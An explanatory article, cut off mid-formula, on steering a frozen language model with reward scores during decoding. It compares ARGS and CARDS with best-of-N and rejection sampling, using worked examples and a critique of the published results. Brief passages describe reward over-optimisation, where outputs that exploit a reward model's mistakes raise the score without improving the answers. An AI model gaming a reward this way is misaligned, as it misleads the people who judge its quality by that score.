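# Steering a Frozen Language Model with Reward Scores During Generation: ARGS and CARDS Compared

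## What it means to steer a frozen model with a reward

Reward-guided decoding is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. A second model, the reward model, scores text by how well it matches what people prefer, and those scores influence which words the language model produces. The language model (the base model) is called "frozen" because its weights don't change. The approach is also called decoding-time, test-time or inference-time alignment. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) applies the reward to every next token. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces CARDS, which applies it to short runs of tokens.

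### Writing one token at a time

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary at between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens. The model takes a prefix (the prompt plus any response generated already) and computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates these logits and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives probabilities that add up to one. A decoding rule picks a token, the token is appended to the prefix, and the model runs again.

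Greedy decoding, the simplest rule, always takes the most probable token, but the resulting text tends to fall into loops. Sampling instead draws each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so it sometimes picks implausible ones. Aboulalaâ calculates that if implausible tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step, a 500-token response will almost certainly contain at least one. Top-k sampling addresses this by drawing only from the k most likely tokens.

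The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities. Multiplying hundreds of small numbers is awkward, so practitioners add their logarithms instead. For example, tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1 have log-probabilities of about −0.69 and −2.30, and the pair has a log-probability of about −3.00. Adding a reward r to a log-probability multiplies the probability by exp(r), which is how the reward influences the text.

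### Learning the reward from pairs of responses

To train a reward model, developers show people two full responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard tool for paired comparisons, connects those choices to a hidden score r. For a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂, it sets the probability that a person prefers y₁ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

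Equal scores mean a coin toss. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the collected pairs, where y_w is the response the person chose and y_l the other one. The loss is 0.69 at a tie and shrinks towards zero as the chosen response pulls ahead. The network is typically the base model with one extra linear layer that outputs a single number, as Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, describe.

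This loss depends only on the differences between scores. Adding five points to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. The scores are also noisy. In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained an 11-billion-parameter model to rank pairs of responses, and it agreed with the human choice on about 73% of held-out summarisation pairs and 70% of assistant dialogues.

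### The shared goal and its solution

With a judge that unreliable, chasing the highest score is risky. The usual objective therefore charges a fee for moving away from the base model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big)$$

Here π_base is the base model's distribution over full responses and π is the steered one. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_base(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as π gives more probability to responses the base model would rarely write. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for penalizing this divergence: it keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the output from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. Beta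 sets the weight of the penalty, so a smaller beta allows stronger steering.

This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Dividing the objective by −beta turns it into the task of minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}\right].$$

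The lower part of that last fraction would be a probability distribution if it added up to one over all responses. It adds up to something else, which goes by the name of Z:

$$Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

So divide by Z, and give the division back outside the average. The quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ π\*) − log Z(x), with

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

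Log Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions are identical. The best π is therefore π\*, the reward-tilted distribution, which multiplies each response's probability under the base model by exp(reward/beta) and rescales the results to sum to one. A response's log-probability under π\* is its base log-probability plus reward/beta, minus a constant.

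Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt, and the base model can give only three answers. A is "Just wash it." B advises blotting and a cold soak. C gives a full method and warns against hot water. The probabilities and rewards in this example are invented.

| Response | Base probability | Reward | Tilted, beta = 1 | Tilted, beta = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
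| B | 0.25 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.05 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.52 |

At beta = 1, the multipliers are exp(0) = 1, exp(1) = 2.72 and exp(2) = 7.39. The weights are 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37, and dividing each by their sum, Z = 1.75, gives the fourth column. At beta = 0.5, the multipliers are 1, 7.39 and 54.6, Z is 5.28, and the rare good answer becomes the most likely one. Average reward rises from 0.35 under the base model to 0.81 at beta = 1 and 1.38 at beta = 0.5.

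Always answering C scores lower than the tilted distribution because of its large KL penalty. At beta = 1, this policy gets a reward of 2 minus a penalty of log(1/0.05) = 3.00, for a total of −1.00. The unchanged base model scores 0.35, and the tilted distribution scores 0.56. At beta = 0.5, the penalty is halved, so always answering C scores 0.50, still below the tilted distribution's 0.83.

### Training towards the target, or sampling towards it

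Most developers have pursued this objective by changing the model's weights. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fine-tune a model on good examples, fit a reward model to human preferences, and then train the language model to raise its reward minus the KL penalty, usually with PPO. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model. They rearrange the formula for π\* to write the reward as beta times log(π\*/π_base) plus a constant for each prompt. The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the constant cancels and the language model can learn directly from the preference pairs.

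Fine-tuning a model to match preferences produces new weights with one set of preferences built in. Khanov and colleagues object that PPO is unstable and takes a lot of compute, and that developers must run it again whenever the reward model changes. Xu and colleagues similarly object that users want different mixtures of caution and help, and each mixture requires its own training run. If the base model stays frozen, developers can change the preferences by swapping the reward model, but every response then takes extra compute to generate.

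### Why nobody can sample the target directly

The weight π_base(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/beta) is easy to compute for any one response, because the base model supplies the probability and the reward model supplies the score. But computing Z requires summing that weight over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10^601 sequences of 128 tokens, which is too many to enumerate.

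Z is also the average of exp(reward/beta) over the base model's responses, so averaging over a sample of them gives an estimate. The estimate is poor exactly when steering is strong. In the example at beta = 0.5, response C contributes over half of Z but appears only once in twenty draws on average, so a small sample will often miss it and greatly underestimate Z.

Knowing Z would not be enough, because a language model writes from left to right. To choose the first token correctly, it would need to know, for each candidate, the total weight of all responses that begin with it. It would then need new totals for each later token. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, show that a model with exact knowledge of these totals could sample π\* token by token without error, but that computing them is typically intractable too.

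### Best-of-N and whole-response rejection sampling

The obvious solution is to score responses only after the base model has finished them. Best-of-N draws N full responses independently, scores each one, and returns the one with the highest score. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes it as among the most widely used methods of this kind.

Best-of-N only approximates the tilted distribution. With N = 4, the three-answer example yields A 24% of the time, B 57% and C 19%. No value of beta produces those figures, because tilting multiplies the odds by the same factor for each point of reward, whereas here the factor is 6.7 from A to B and 1.6 from B to C. A larger N doesn't close the gap for a fixed beta either, since best-of-100 returns C more than 99% of the time. A variant called *Soft Best-of-n* does converge to the tilted distribution. It picks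 among the n candidates at random, with weights that favour high rewards, and *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that its KL distance from the tilted distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

Plain best-of-N uses only the ranking of the candidates, so multiplying every reward by ten changes nothing, as Sriraman and Block (2026) point out in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. Under the tilted distribution, the same multiplication is equivalent to dividing beta by ten. N sets the strength of best-of-N, and it can be set too high. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy on grade-school maths problems first rose with N and later fell, while the reward model's scores kept climbing. This is over-optimisation, in which the score improves but the thing it was meant to measure does not. Sriraman and Block prove that, with N well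 chosen, best-of-N is close to the best any such method can do at winning pairwise comparisons, which makes it a serious baseline for more complex methods.

Rejection sampling aims at the tilted distribution itself. It draws one full response from the base model and accepts it with probability

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - r_{\max}}{\beta}\right),$$

where r_max is the highest reward any response can get. After a rejection it starts again. The accepted responses follow π\* exactly, and Z never has to be known. (RLHF papers often say "rejection sampling" when they mean best-of-N, as Liu and colleagues warn.) In practice nobody knows r_max either. Liu and colleagues estimate the acceptance probabilities from 64 sampled responses, and Li and colleagues describe a version that puts a constant in its place, at some cost in accuracy.

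Rejection sampling seldom accepts a response. Its average acceptance rate is the average of the expression above over the base model's responses. In the example, that is 24% at beta = 1, or about four responses for each one kept, and just under 10% at beta = 0.5, or about ten. (Li and colleagues give the expected number of rejections as the largest value of exp(r/beta), which leaves out the division by Z and would make the answer depend on the arbitrary zero point of the reward.) At 128 tokens a response, the stronger setting generates about 1,300 tokens to deliver 128, while best-of-4 generates 512.

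Much of that computation is avoidable. If an answer goes wrong in its opening sentence, both methods still generate the remaining hundred tokens before scoring it. Long responses make the waste far worse, because the mismatch between base model and target compounds. Rohatgi and colleagues describe cases where the target never more than doubles the probability of any single step, yet some whole response of H steps becomes at least 2^H times as likely as under the base model. The running time of whole-response rejection sampling grows with this whole-response ratio, which is at least about a million for 20 steps. A sampler that could correct itself at each step, given exact information about how every prefix would turn out, would need computation on the order of 2 × 20.

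### Steering before the response is finished

That gap is the reason to use the reward earlier. Best-of-N uses it only on complete responses, and the opposite extreme is to use it at every token. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) did this before ARGS with a method called RAD. At each step, RAD adds a multiple of the reward to the logits of the k most likely tokens and samples from the result. (The paper calls this multiple beta, which is the inverse of beta as used above.) Guiding the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA with a small reward model added about 3% more computation. ARGS follows the same pattern with a reward model trained on human preferences between full responses.

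Token-level steering discards very little of the base model's text, but it calls the reward model constantly. With k = 10, a 128-token response requires 1,280 reward scores, compared with four for best-of-4. Li and colleagues see the two methods as imbalanced in opposite ways, with token-level steering overusing the reward model and best-of-n overusing the base model. CARDS sits between them. It samples a segment, scores it, and either keeps it or tries again, so a bad opening wastes a few dozen tokens at most.

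*The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes another compromise. The method starts with the best of four full responses, then repeatedly cuts the current response at a random point, regenerates the rest, and accepts or rejects the new version by comparing the two rewards. Z cancels out of that comparison. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction-following, this method raised the score of a frozen Qwen3-8B base model from 8.8 to 44.5.

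Some methods apply the reward model only to complete responses, but ARGS and CARDS have to score text that stops mid-answer. They do this with an ordinary reward model, trained on finished responses. Deng and Raffel instead trained RAD's reward model to predict the final score from every prefix.

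## Adding a reward to each candidate next token: ARGS

ARGS stands for Alignment as Reward-Guided Search. At each step, the base model proposes a handful of likely next tokens, and the reward model scores the text that each would produce. ARGS then chooses a token based on both its likelihood under the base model and its reward score. Khanov and colleagues presented the method at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024.

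### One step of the algorithm

ARGS has two main settings: k, the number of candidate tokens at each step, and w, the reward coefficient. Each step runs as follows.

1. The base model processes the prefix and assigns a log-probability to every token in its vocabulary.
2. ARGS keeps the k most probable tokens and drops the rest.
3. It appends each of the k tokens to its own copy of the prefix, which gives k texts that differ only in their last token.
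4. The reward model scores each of these texts.
5. ARGS multiplies each reward by w and adds it to the token's log-probability.
6. It selects one token using these sums, appends it to the prefix, and starts again, until the response reaches the chosen length.

For a candidate token v, the sum in the fifth step is

$$\text{score}(v) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid \text{prefix}) + w \cdot r(\text{prefix}, v).$$

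The version called ARGS-greedy always takes the token with the highest score. Suppose the user with the wine-stained shirt has asked for help, and the response so far is "You should". With k = 3, w = 1.5 and invented numbers, the step looks like this:

| Next token | Probability | Log-probability | Reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.67 | −0.4 | 1.0 | −0.4 + 1.5 = 1.1 |
| blot | 0.20 | −1.6 | 2.2 | −1.6 + 3.3 = 1.7 |
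| dab | 0.05 | −3.0 | 2.4 | −3.0 + 3.6 = 0.6 |

Ordinary greedy decoding would select "first". ARGS-greedy selects "blot", because its higher reward outweighs its lower probability. The token "dab" has the highest reward of the three but still comes last, because the base model gives it such a low probability.

The coefficient w sets how much reward counts relative to log-probability. One token overtakes another when w times its lead in reward is larger than its deficit in log-probability. Here "blot" trails "first" by 1.2 in log-probability and leads it by 1.2 in reward, so it overtakes "first" at any w above 1. "Dab" trails "blot" by 1.4 in log-probability and leads it by only 0.2 in reward, so it needs a w above 7 to overtake "blot". At w = 0 the reward has no effect, and ARGS-greedy becomes ordinary greedy decoding.

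Khanov and colleagues illustrate the method with the prefix "Hacking a bank account". The base model's top candidate is "requires", which leads to a sentence about getting a victim's details. The second candidate, "is", has a higher reward (0.78, against 0.32 for "requires"). After weighting, its score is 2.19 against 1.39, and the sentence goes on to call hacking illegal and unethical. A single token can change the direction of the answer because the base model conditions every later token on it.

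The base model and the reward model must divide text into tokens in the same way. The code that Khanov and colleagues released with *Alignment as Reward-Guided Search* passes the base model's token numbers straight to the reward model, and its instructions require a shared tokenizer. This limits the claim that developers can swap in any reward model. A reward model from a different model family would need an extra step that turns the tokens back into text and splits it again.

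### Sampling instead of taking the maximum

The second version, ARGS-stochastic, draws the next token at random from a softmax over the k scores:

$$P(v) = \frac{\exp\big(\text{score}(v)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{u}\exp\big(\text{score}(u)/\tau\big)}.$$

The sum runs over the k candidates, and τ is the sampling temperature. A higher τ makes the candidates' probabilities more even, and as τ approaches zero the rule becomes ARGS-greedy. Khanov and colleagues used τ = 0.7. In the example, sampling among the three tokens at that temperature without the reward would pick "first" 83% of the time, "blot" 15% and "dab" 2%. Adding the reward changes these to 26%, 61% and 13%.

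The temperature τ divides the whole score, including the reward, so lowering it strengthens the steering as well as reducing the randomness. With w = 1.5 and τ = 0.7, the reward's effective multiplier is about 2.1.

At τ = 1, ARGS-stochastic samples each candidate with probability proportional to its base probability times exp(w · r). This is the reward tilt applied to one token, with w in place of 1/beta. ARGS-stochastic still doesn't sample exactly from the reward-tilted distribution, because that would require the total weight of all the responses that begin with each candidate. It instead uses a single score for the unfinished text, which is only as reliable as the reward model's scores for incomplete answers.

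### Only differences in reward count

Training on preference pairs leaves the zero point of the reward arbitrary, but this doesn't affect how ARGS chooses tokens. If the reward model gave every text five extra points, then with w = 1.5 each score in the example would rise by 7.5, to 8.6, 9.2 and 8.1, and "blot" would still have the highest score. The sampling probabilities wouldn't change either, because the common factor exp(7.5/τ) cancels.

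The published formula uses the base model's "assigned output" for a token, which could mean either its logit or its log-probability. The released code adds the weighted reward to the raw logit. Both versions select the same token because the logit and log-probability differ by an amount that is the same for every token at a given step, so the same cancellation applies.

Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling w, which is one reason a value of w chosen for one reward model may not suit another.

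The cancellation also clarifies what ARGS-greedy is searching for. At each step, all k candidates share the same earlier text, so subtracting that text's reward from every candidate changes nothing. Write r₀ for the reward of the prompt alone and r_t for the reward after t response tokens. ARGS-greedy then picks the token that maximises

$$\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid \text{prefix}) + w\,(r_t - r_{t-1}).$$

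Over a response of T tokens, the log-probabilities add up to the log-probability of the whole response. The reward terms collapse, because each r_t appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except at the two ends:

$$\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) + w\, r(x,y) - w\, r_0.$$

With w = 1/beta, this is the log-probability of the response under the reward-tilted distribution, up to a constant. ARGS-greedy therefore searches for the most probable response under that distribution, with beta = 0.67 when w = 1.5. It chooses one token at a time and never revises earlier tokens, so it can easily miss that response.

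### Why ARGS is not beam search in the usual sense

Some later papers describe ARGS as a form of beam search. *LLMdoctor* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) says that it "integrates alignment into beam search" and expands its name as Autoregressive Reward Search. Neither the description nor the name matches the original paper. The released code may have encouraged the beam search error, because it calls k the "pre_screen_beam_width". *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) accurately describes the greedy version as choosing the single next token with the highest combined score.

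Beam search with a beam width of b keeps b partial responses. At each step, it extends each of them with likely next tokens, ranks all the extended versions by their total log-probability, and keeps the best b. Greedy decoding is the special case b = 1. ARGS also keeps just one partial response after each step. Its k is the number of next tokens it considers before choosing one, so raising k from 10 to 40 doesn't change how many partial responses it keeps.

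Adding rewards to a true beam search would change the ranking rule. The search would need to score each partial response by its total log-probability so far plus w times its current reward. The reward of the earlier text would no longer cancel, because the competing responses would have different earlier text.

The wine-stain example shows what a wider beam can gain. ARGS-greedy chose "blot" and discarded "first". Suppose the best next token after "blot" is "the", and the best next token after "first" is "blot":

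| Partial response | Total log-probability | Reward | Score at w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| You should blot the | −1.6 − 0.2 = −1.8 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| You should first blot | −0.4 − 0.3 = −0.7 | 2.3 | 2.75 |

The second response is better on both counts. The word "first" received little reward by itself because it has nothing to do with stains, and its benefit showed only after the next token was added. A beam search with b = 2 would have kept both openings and would now rank "You should first blot" highest. ARGS never scores that text because it keeps only one prefix and can only add tokens to the end of it. It can't restore a token it rejected at an earlier position.

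Adding up the ARGS scores from each step would give the wrong ranking. The response beginning "blot the" would get 1.7 + 3.1 = 4.8, and the one beginning "first blot" would get 1.1 + 3.15 = 4.25. The sum counts the first word's reward at both steps, which favours responses that score well early. This problem can't arise in ARGS itself, because it generates only one response.

A wider beam reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. Once all b responses in the beam share the same opening words, the search can't return to a different opening. Likely token-by-token extensions also tend to resemble each other, so the responses in the beam may differ only in small details.

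### Chunk-level beam search

Searching over longer pieces gives the reward model more text to score. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (2024) defines chunk-level beam search, which keeps W partial responses. For each one, the base model samples K continuations of L tokens. The search keeps the best W of the resulting W × K responses and repeats.

The base model influences the result here by generating the chunks, so text to which it assigns low probability rarely becomes a candidate. Its log-probability isn't used in the ranking. In ARGS, the base model selects k tokens, and the ranking combines its log-probabilities with the reward.

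*Weak-to-Strong Search* also gets its scores from a different source, a pair of small language models, one tuned on preferences and one not. It ranks each partial response by its log-probability under the tuned model minus its log-probability under the untuned one. This works because, as in DPO, the log-ratio of a tuned model to its starting point can serve as a reward. If the small models use a different vocabulary from the base model, the method converts the sampled chunk to text and tokenises it again.

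*Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (2024) uses the same search with a value function, which estimates the reward a partial response will receive once it is complete. It scores each candidate by subtracting the value of the prompt from the value of the partial response. The prompt's value is the same for every candidate, so subtracting it doesn't change the ranking. The paper reports that chunk-level beam search outperformed best-of-N in earlier work, but adds that the search needs an effective value function.

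Lin and Zhang ran a version with an ordinary reward model, which is more comparable to ARGS. They kept 6 partial responses and sampled 6 chunks of up to 30 tokens for each, so the reward model scored 36 candidates in every round. On 150 prompts from a standard assistant-dialogue dataset, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as base model, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the chunk-level search an average score of 8.39, ARGS-greedy 8.12 and the unsteered model 8.03. With a 3-billion-parameter base model and a weaker reward model, ARGS scored highest at 8.09, compared with 7.91 for the chunk-level search and 7.66 without steering. The two methods differ in several ways, so these results don't isolate the effect of keeping more partial responses, but they do show that the wider search isn't reliably better.

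### The 2024 experiments

Khanov and colleagues ran their main test on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an AI assistant. It has 112,000 training examples and 12,500 test examples. Each example has a prompt and two responses, and crowd workers marked which response was more helpful and harmless. For the base model, the researchers fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-7B on the preferred responses. They built the reward model from this fine-tuned model, and it scored the preferred response higher in 74.58% of the validation pairs.

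The researchers compared ARGS with greedy decoding and three other standard decoding rules. Top-k sampling drew each token from the 40 most likely, and nucleus sampling drew from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability was at least 95%. Contrastive search is designed to produce text that is both likely and varied. For ARGS, the researchers used w = 1.5 and k = 10, the values that gave the highest average reward on validation data. Each method could generate up to 128 new tokens.

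ARGS reports three automatic metrics. Average reward is the reward model's mean score for the finished responses. Diversity measures how little a response repeats itself. It is the share of two-word sequences that are unique, multiplied by the same shares for three-word and four-word sequences. (The sequences may be of tokens instead of words, depending on the implementation.) Coherence measures how close the response is in meaning to the prompt, using the similarity between numerical representations of the two texts.

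| Method, fine-tuned LLaMA-7B | Average reward | Diversity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5.73 | 0.619 | 0.544 |
| Top-k sampling | 5.48 | 0.783 | 0.551 |
| Nucleus sampling | 5.12 | 0.813 | 0.542 |
| Contrastive search | 5.25 | 0.824 | 0.470 |
| ARGS-stochastic | 6.56 | 0.772 | 0.525 |
| ARGS-greedy | 6.87 | 0.670 | 0.526 |

ARGS-greedy raised the average reward by 1.14 points over greedy decoding and repeated itself somewhat less, with a small loss of coherence. But greedy decoding has low diversity, and all three standard alternatives to it produced more varied text than ARGS-greedy. For a user who wants varied text, the comparison between ARGS-stochastic and top-k sampling is more useful. ARGS-stochastic raised the reward by 1.08 points over top-k sampling, while diversity fell slightly and coherence dropped from 0.551 to 0.525.

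The paper's headline figure is a 19.56% improvement in average reward. This percentage depends on the reward's zero point, which is arbitrary. If the reward model added ten points to every score, the same 1.14-point gain would be an improvement of about 7%.

ARGS also raised the reward of the original LLaMA-7B, which had not been fine-tuned, from 3.98 to 5.03. The fine-tuned model still scored higher with plain greedy decoding, at 5.73. In this experiment, steering added to the benefit of fine-tuning on good examples but did not replace it.

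The number of candidates had little effect, with similar results at k = 10 and k = 40. The scoring rule may explain this. If the top token has a log-probability of −0.4 and an unlikely candidate has −8, the unlikely candidate needs a reward more than five points higher to outscore the top token at w = 1.5, and adding a single token rarely changes the reward that much. The coefficient w had a larger effect, and the average reward rose and then fell as w grew.

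### How far the scores can be trusted

These tests used the same reward model to guide ARGS and to score its results. A higher average reward therefore shows that the search raised the score it was designed to raise. It is weak evidence that the answers were better, since text that exploited the reward model's mistakes would also score higher.

For a more independent check, the researchers asked GPT-4 to compare responses to 300 randomly chosen test prompts. GPT-4 read each pair in random order and scored both responses from 1 to 10. ARGS-greedy won or tied 64.33% of comparisons against greedy decoding, 62.00% against contrastive search, 55.33% against nucleus sampling and 54.33% against top-k sampling.

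The advantage over greedy decoding is fairly well supported, but it is smaller than the reward scores would suggest. If the 1.14-point gap held on every prompt, the Bradley-Terry model would predict a win about 76% of the time, even before counting draws. The results against the two sampling methods are much less certain. ARGS lost 45.67% of its comparisons with top-k sampling, so if more than about 9% of those comparisons were draws, it lost more often than it won. With 300 prompts, the sampling error is also between five and six percentage points in either direction.

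GPT-4's instructions may also have helped ARGS, because they included rating harmlessness, helpfulness and level of detail, which favours fuller answers. In five of the six examples in the paper, greedy decoding produced a question or a request for clarification, while ARGS attempted an answer. One user asked for job-interview advice and had already listed the kinds of work they wanted. Greedy decoding asked again what kind of work they would like, while ARGS suggested practising answers aloud, dressing well and bringing documents. On a question about Christmas lights, greedy decoding kept repeating a question about how many strings of lights to connect, while ARGS gave a short plan. The ARGS answer is clearly more useful in both cases.

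Other examples show that ARGS has its own problem with repetition. When asked about materials for a winter glove, it recommended leather and then listed its virtues. Seven of the answer's eight sentences began with "They are also", and it called the gloves durable three times. It also called leather waterproof, which untreated leather is not. When a parent asked how to teach a child addition, five sentences in a row began "I think the best way to", each reusing the last phrase of the one before. By the end, the answer was about how to explain things in general.

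The scoring rule may explain the repetition, though the paper doesn't test this. The reward model may rate another sentence of praise for the gloves as helpful, and the base model gives high probability to continuing a repeated sentence pattern. The rule doesn't penalise repetition directly. ARGS also commits to each token before the sentence is complete, so it can't delete a sentence that turns out to add nothing.

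### The comparison with PPO and DPO

A second set of experiments used OPT, an older family of open models, and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP). The base models had 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and the reward models had 125 and 350 million. ARGS scored higher than greedy decoding in every pairing on 1,000 test prompts. The 350-million-parameter reward model scored all the outputs, including those guided by the smaller reward model. Runs guided by the smaller model are somewhat stronger evidence than the LLaMA test because a different model scored them, although both reward models were trained on the same dataset and probably share some errors.

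The researchers also compared ARGS with two methods that change the base model's weights. All three started from the same fine-tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model, and ARGS used w = 2 and k = 10.

| Method | Average reward | Diversity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS-greedy | 5.98 | 0.322 | 0.390 |
| PPO | 5.88 | 0.247 | 0.264 |
| DPO | 5.65 | 0.096 | 0.372 |

It is reasonable to compare ARGS with PPO on average reward, because PPO was trained against the same reward model that graded the responses. Their average rewards were nearly equal, and ARGS had a win-tie rate of 72.33% against PPO with GPT-4 as the judge. DPO is at a disadvantage on average reward because it never uses that reward model. Its diversity score is also very low, at 0.096. A response would get that score if fewer than half of its short word sequences were unique, so the DPO model may have been badly trained.

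A later comparison favored DPO. Shen and colleagues tested the two methods on HH-RLHF with a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, the setting of the original main experiment, and used GPT-4o as the judge. ARGS won 24.5% of the comparisons, drew 3.4% and lost 72.1%. Their test differs from the 2024 comparison in its base model, data and judge, and they were promoting a competing method. Even so, the 2024 lead over DPO was measured by the score that ARGS was built to raise, and ARGS did not keep that lead under an outside judge.

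## Sampling a segment and keeping or rejecting it: CARDS

CARDS, short for Cascade Reward Sampling, lets the base model write several tokens before the reward model scores the text. The reward model can then score "You should first blot the stain with a clean cloth", whereas in ARGS it had to score fragments such as "You should first" after each new word.

### The loop

Li and colleagues call each run a segment. The loop works like this:

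1. The base model processes the prefix and gives a probability for every possible next token.
2. CARDS computes the entropy of those probabilities, which measures how widely they spread over the vocabulary. If the entropy is below a set threshold, the base model samples a token, appends it and returns to step 1.
3. The segment ends when the entropy reaches the threshold, or when the segment reaches a length cap, such as 32 tokens.
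4. The reward model scores the prefix with the new segment attached. It does this once per segment.
5. CARDS compares this score, r, with a reward threshold, τ, and keeps the segment with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \exp\left(\frac{r-\tau}{\beta}\right)\right\}.$$

6. A segment that passes joins the prefix, and the next one begins. If a segment fails, CARDS deletes it and samples a replacement from the same starting point.

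The first token of a segment has to be exempt from the entropy check, because high entropy at that position ended the previous segment.

The base model's probabilities affect which segments are proposed in step 2, where likely segments come up more often than unlikely ones, but they don't appear in the acceptance rule. CARDS accepts the first candidate that passes, without comparing candidates with each other, so it may need one attempt on an easy prompt and a dozen on a hard one. Chunk-level beam search instead generates a fixed number of candidates every time and keeps the best.

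An ablation by Lin and Zhang gives a rough idea of how much this difference matters. Their method, like CARDS, looks for high-entropy positions, and one stripped-down version sampled several segments and kept the highest-scoring one. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the base model, that version answered 93.0% of ARC-Challenge science questions and 52.9% of the harder MMLU-Pro questions correctly. CARDS scored 91.8% and 50.3% with the same base and reward models. On a safety test that starts each response with the opening words of a harmful answer, the stripped-down version produced harmful content 38.0% of the time and CARDS 35.6%. Neither rule has a clear advantage in these results, and the two setups also differ in other details.

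### Ending a segment where the next token is uncertain

The entropy of the next token is

$$H = -\sum_{v}\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid \text{prefix})\,\log \pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid \text{prefix}).$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it equals log m when m tokens are equally likely and the rest are impossible. Li and colleagues set the entropy threshold at 3.0 for LLaMA-7B and 2.0 for Mistral-7B. With natural logarithms, those values correspond to an even choice among about 20 and about 7 tokens, respectively.

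If the base model gives "cloth" a probability of 0.90, "towel" 0.06 and "rag" 0.04 after the prefix "Blot the stain with a clean", the entropy is 0.39 and the segment continues. After "cloth.", the next sentence could start in many ways. If 25 tokens each have a probability of 0.04, the entropy is 3.22 and CARDS ends the segment there.

A language model's entropy is usually low in the middle of a phrase and high at the start of a new one, where more continuations are plausible. Li and colleagues therefore cut the text at high-entropy tokens, to get segments that make sense on their own. A reward model is trained on complete responses, so a prefix that ends at a natural break should look more like its training data than one that stops mid-phrase. The high-entropy token also becomes the first token of the next segment, so rejecting that segment returns the base model to the point where its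 possible continuations differ most.

Entropy is only a rough guide to where a thought ends. It can also rise in the middle of a sentence, for example after "Then rinse it with", where water, vinegar and soda water are all plausible. When the text is formulaic, entropy can stay low past the ends of several sentences, and the length cap then ends the segment.

The entropy threshold has to be set for each base model. Li and colleagues recommend a value that splits each response into 5 to 10 segments, which means 13 to 26 tokens per segment in a 128-token response. Lin and Zhang tested a method that inserts a token wherever entropy passes a threshold. On harmful prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it inserted 6.3 tokens per hundred at a threshold of 2.0 and 3.1 per hundred, or about one every 32 tokens, at 2.5. So at 3.0, the setting for LLaMA-7B, the length cap would probably end most of this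 newer model's segments.

The CARDS paper gives little evidence for choosing entropy over other measures of uncertainty. Li and colleagues compared it with two alternatives on an example sentence and preferred it because it marked only a few positions as uncertain. Lin and Zhang offer better evidence. When they replaced entropy with the probability of the most likely token, harmful responses on the safety test rose from 26% to 32%, and accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 95% to 91%. But they used entropy to decide where to insert a corrective token, so their results only indirectly support using it to set segment boundaries.

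### A threshold that rises with length

A prefix of 20 tokens has had little chance to earn a high reward. Li and colleagues found that longer prefixes score higher on average, so they let the reward threshold rise as the response grows:

$$r_0 = (1-\alpha)\,r(x) + \alpha\,r^*, \qquad \tau(t) = r_0 + \frac{t}{n}\,(r^*-r_0).$$

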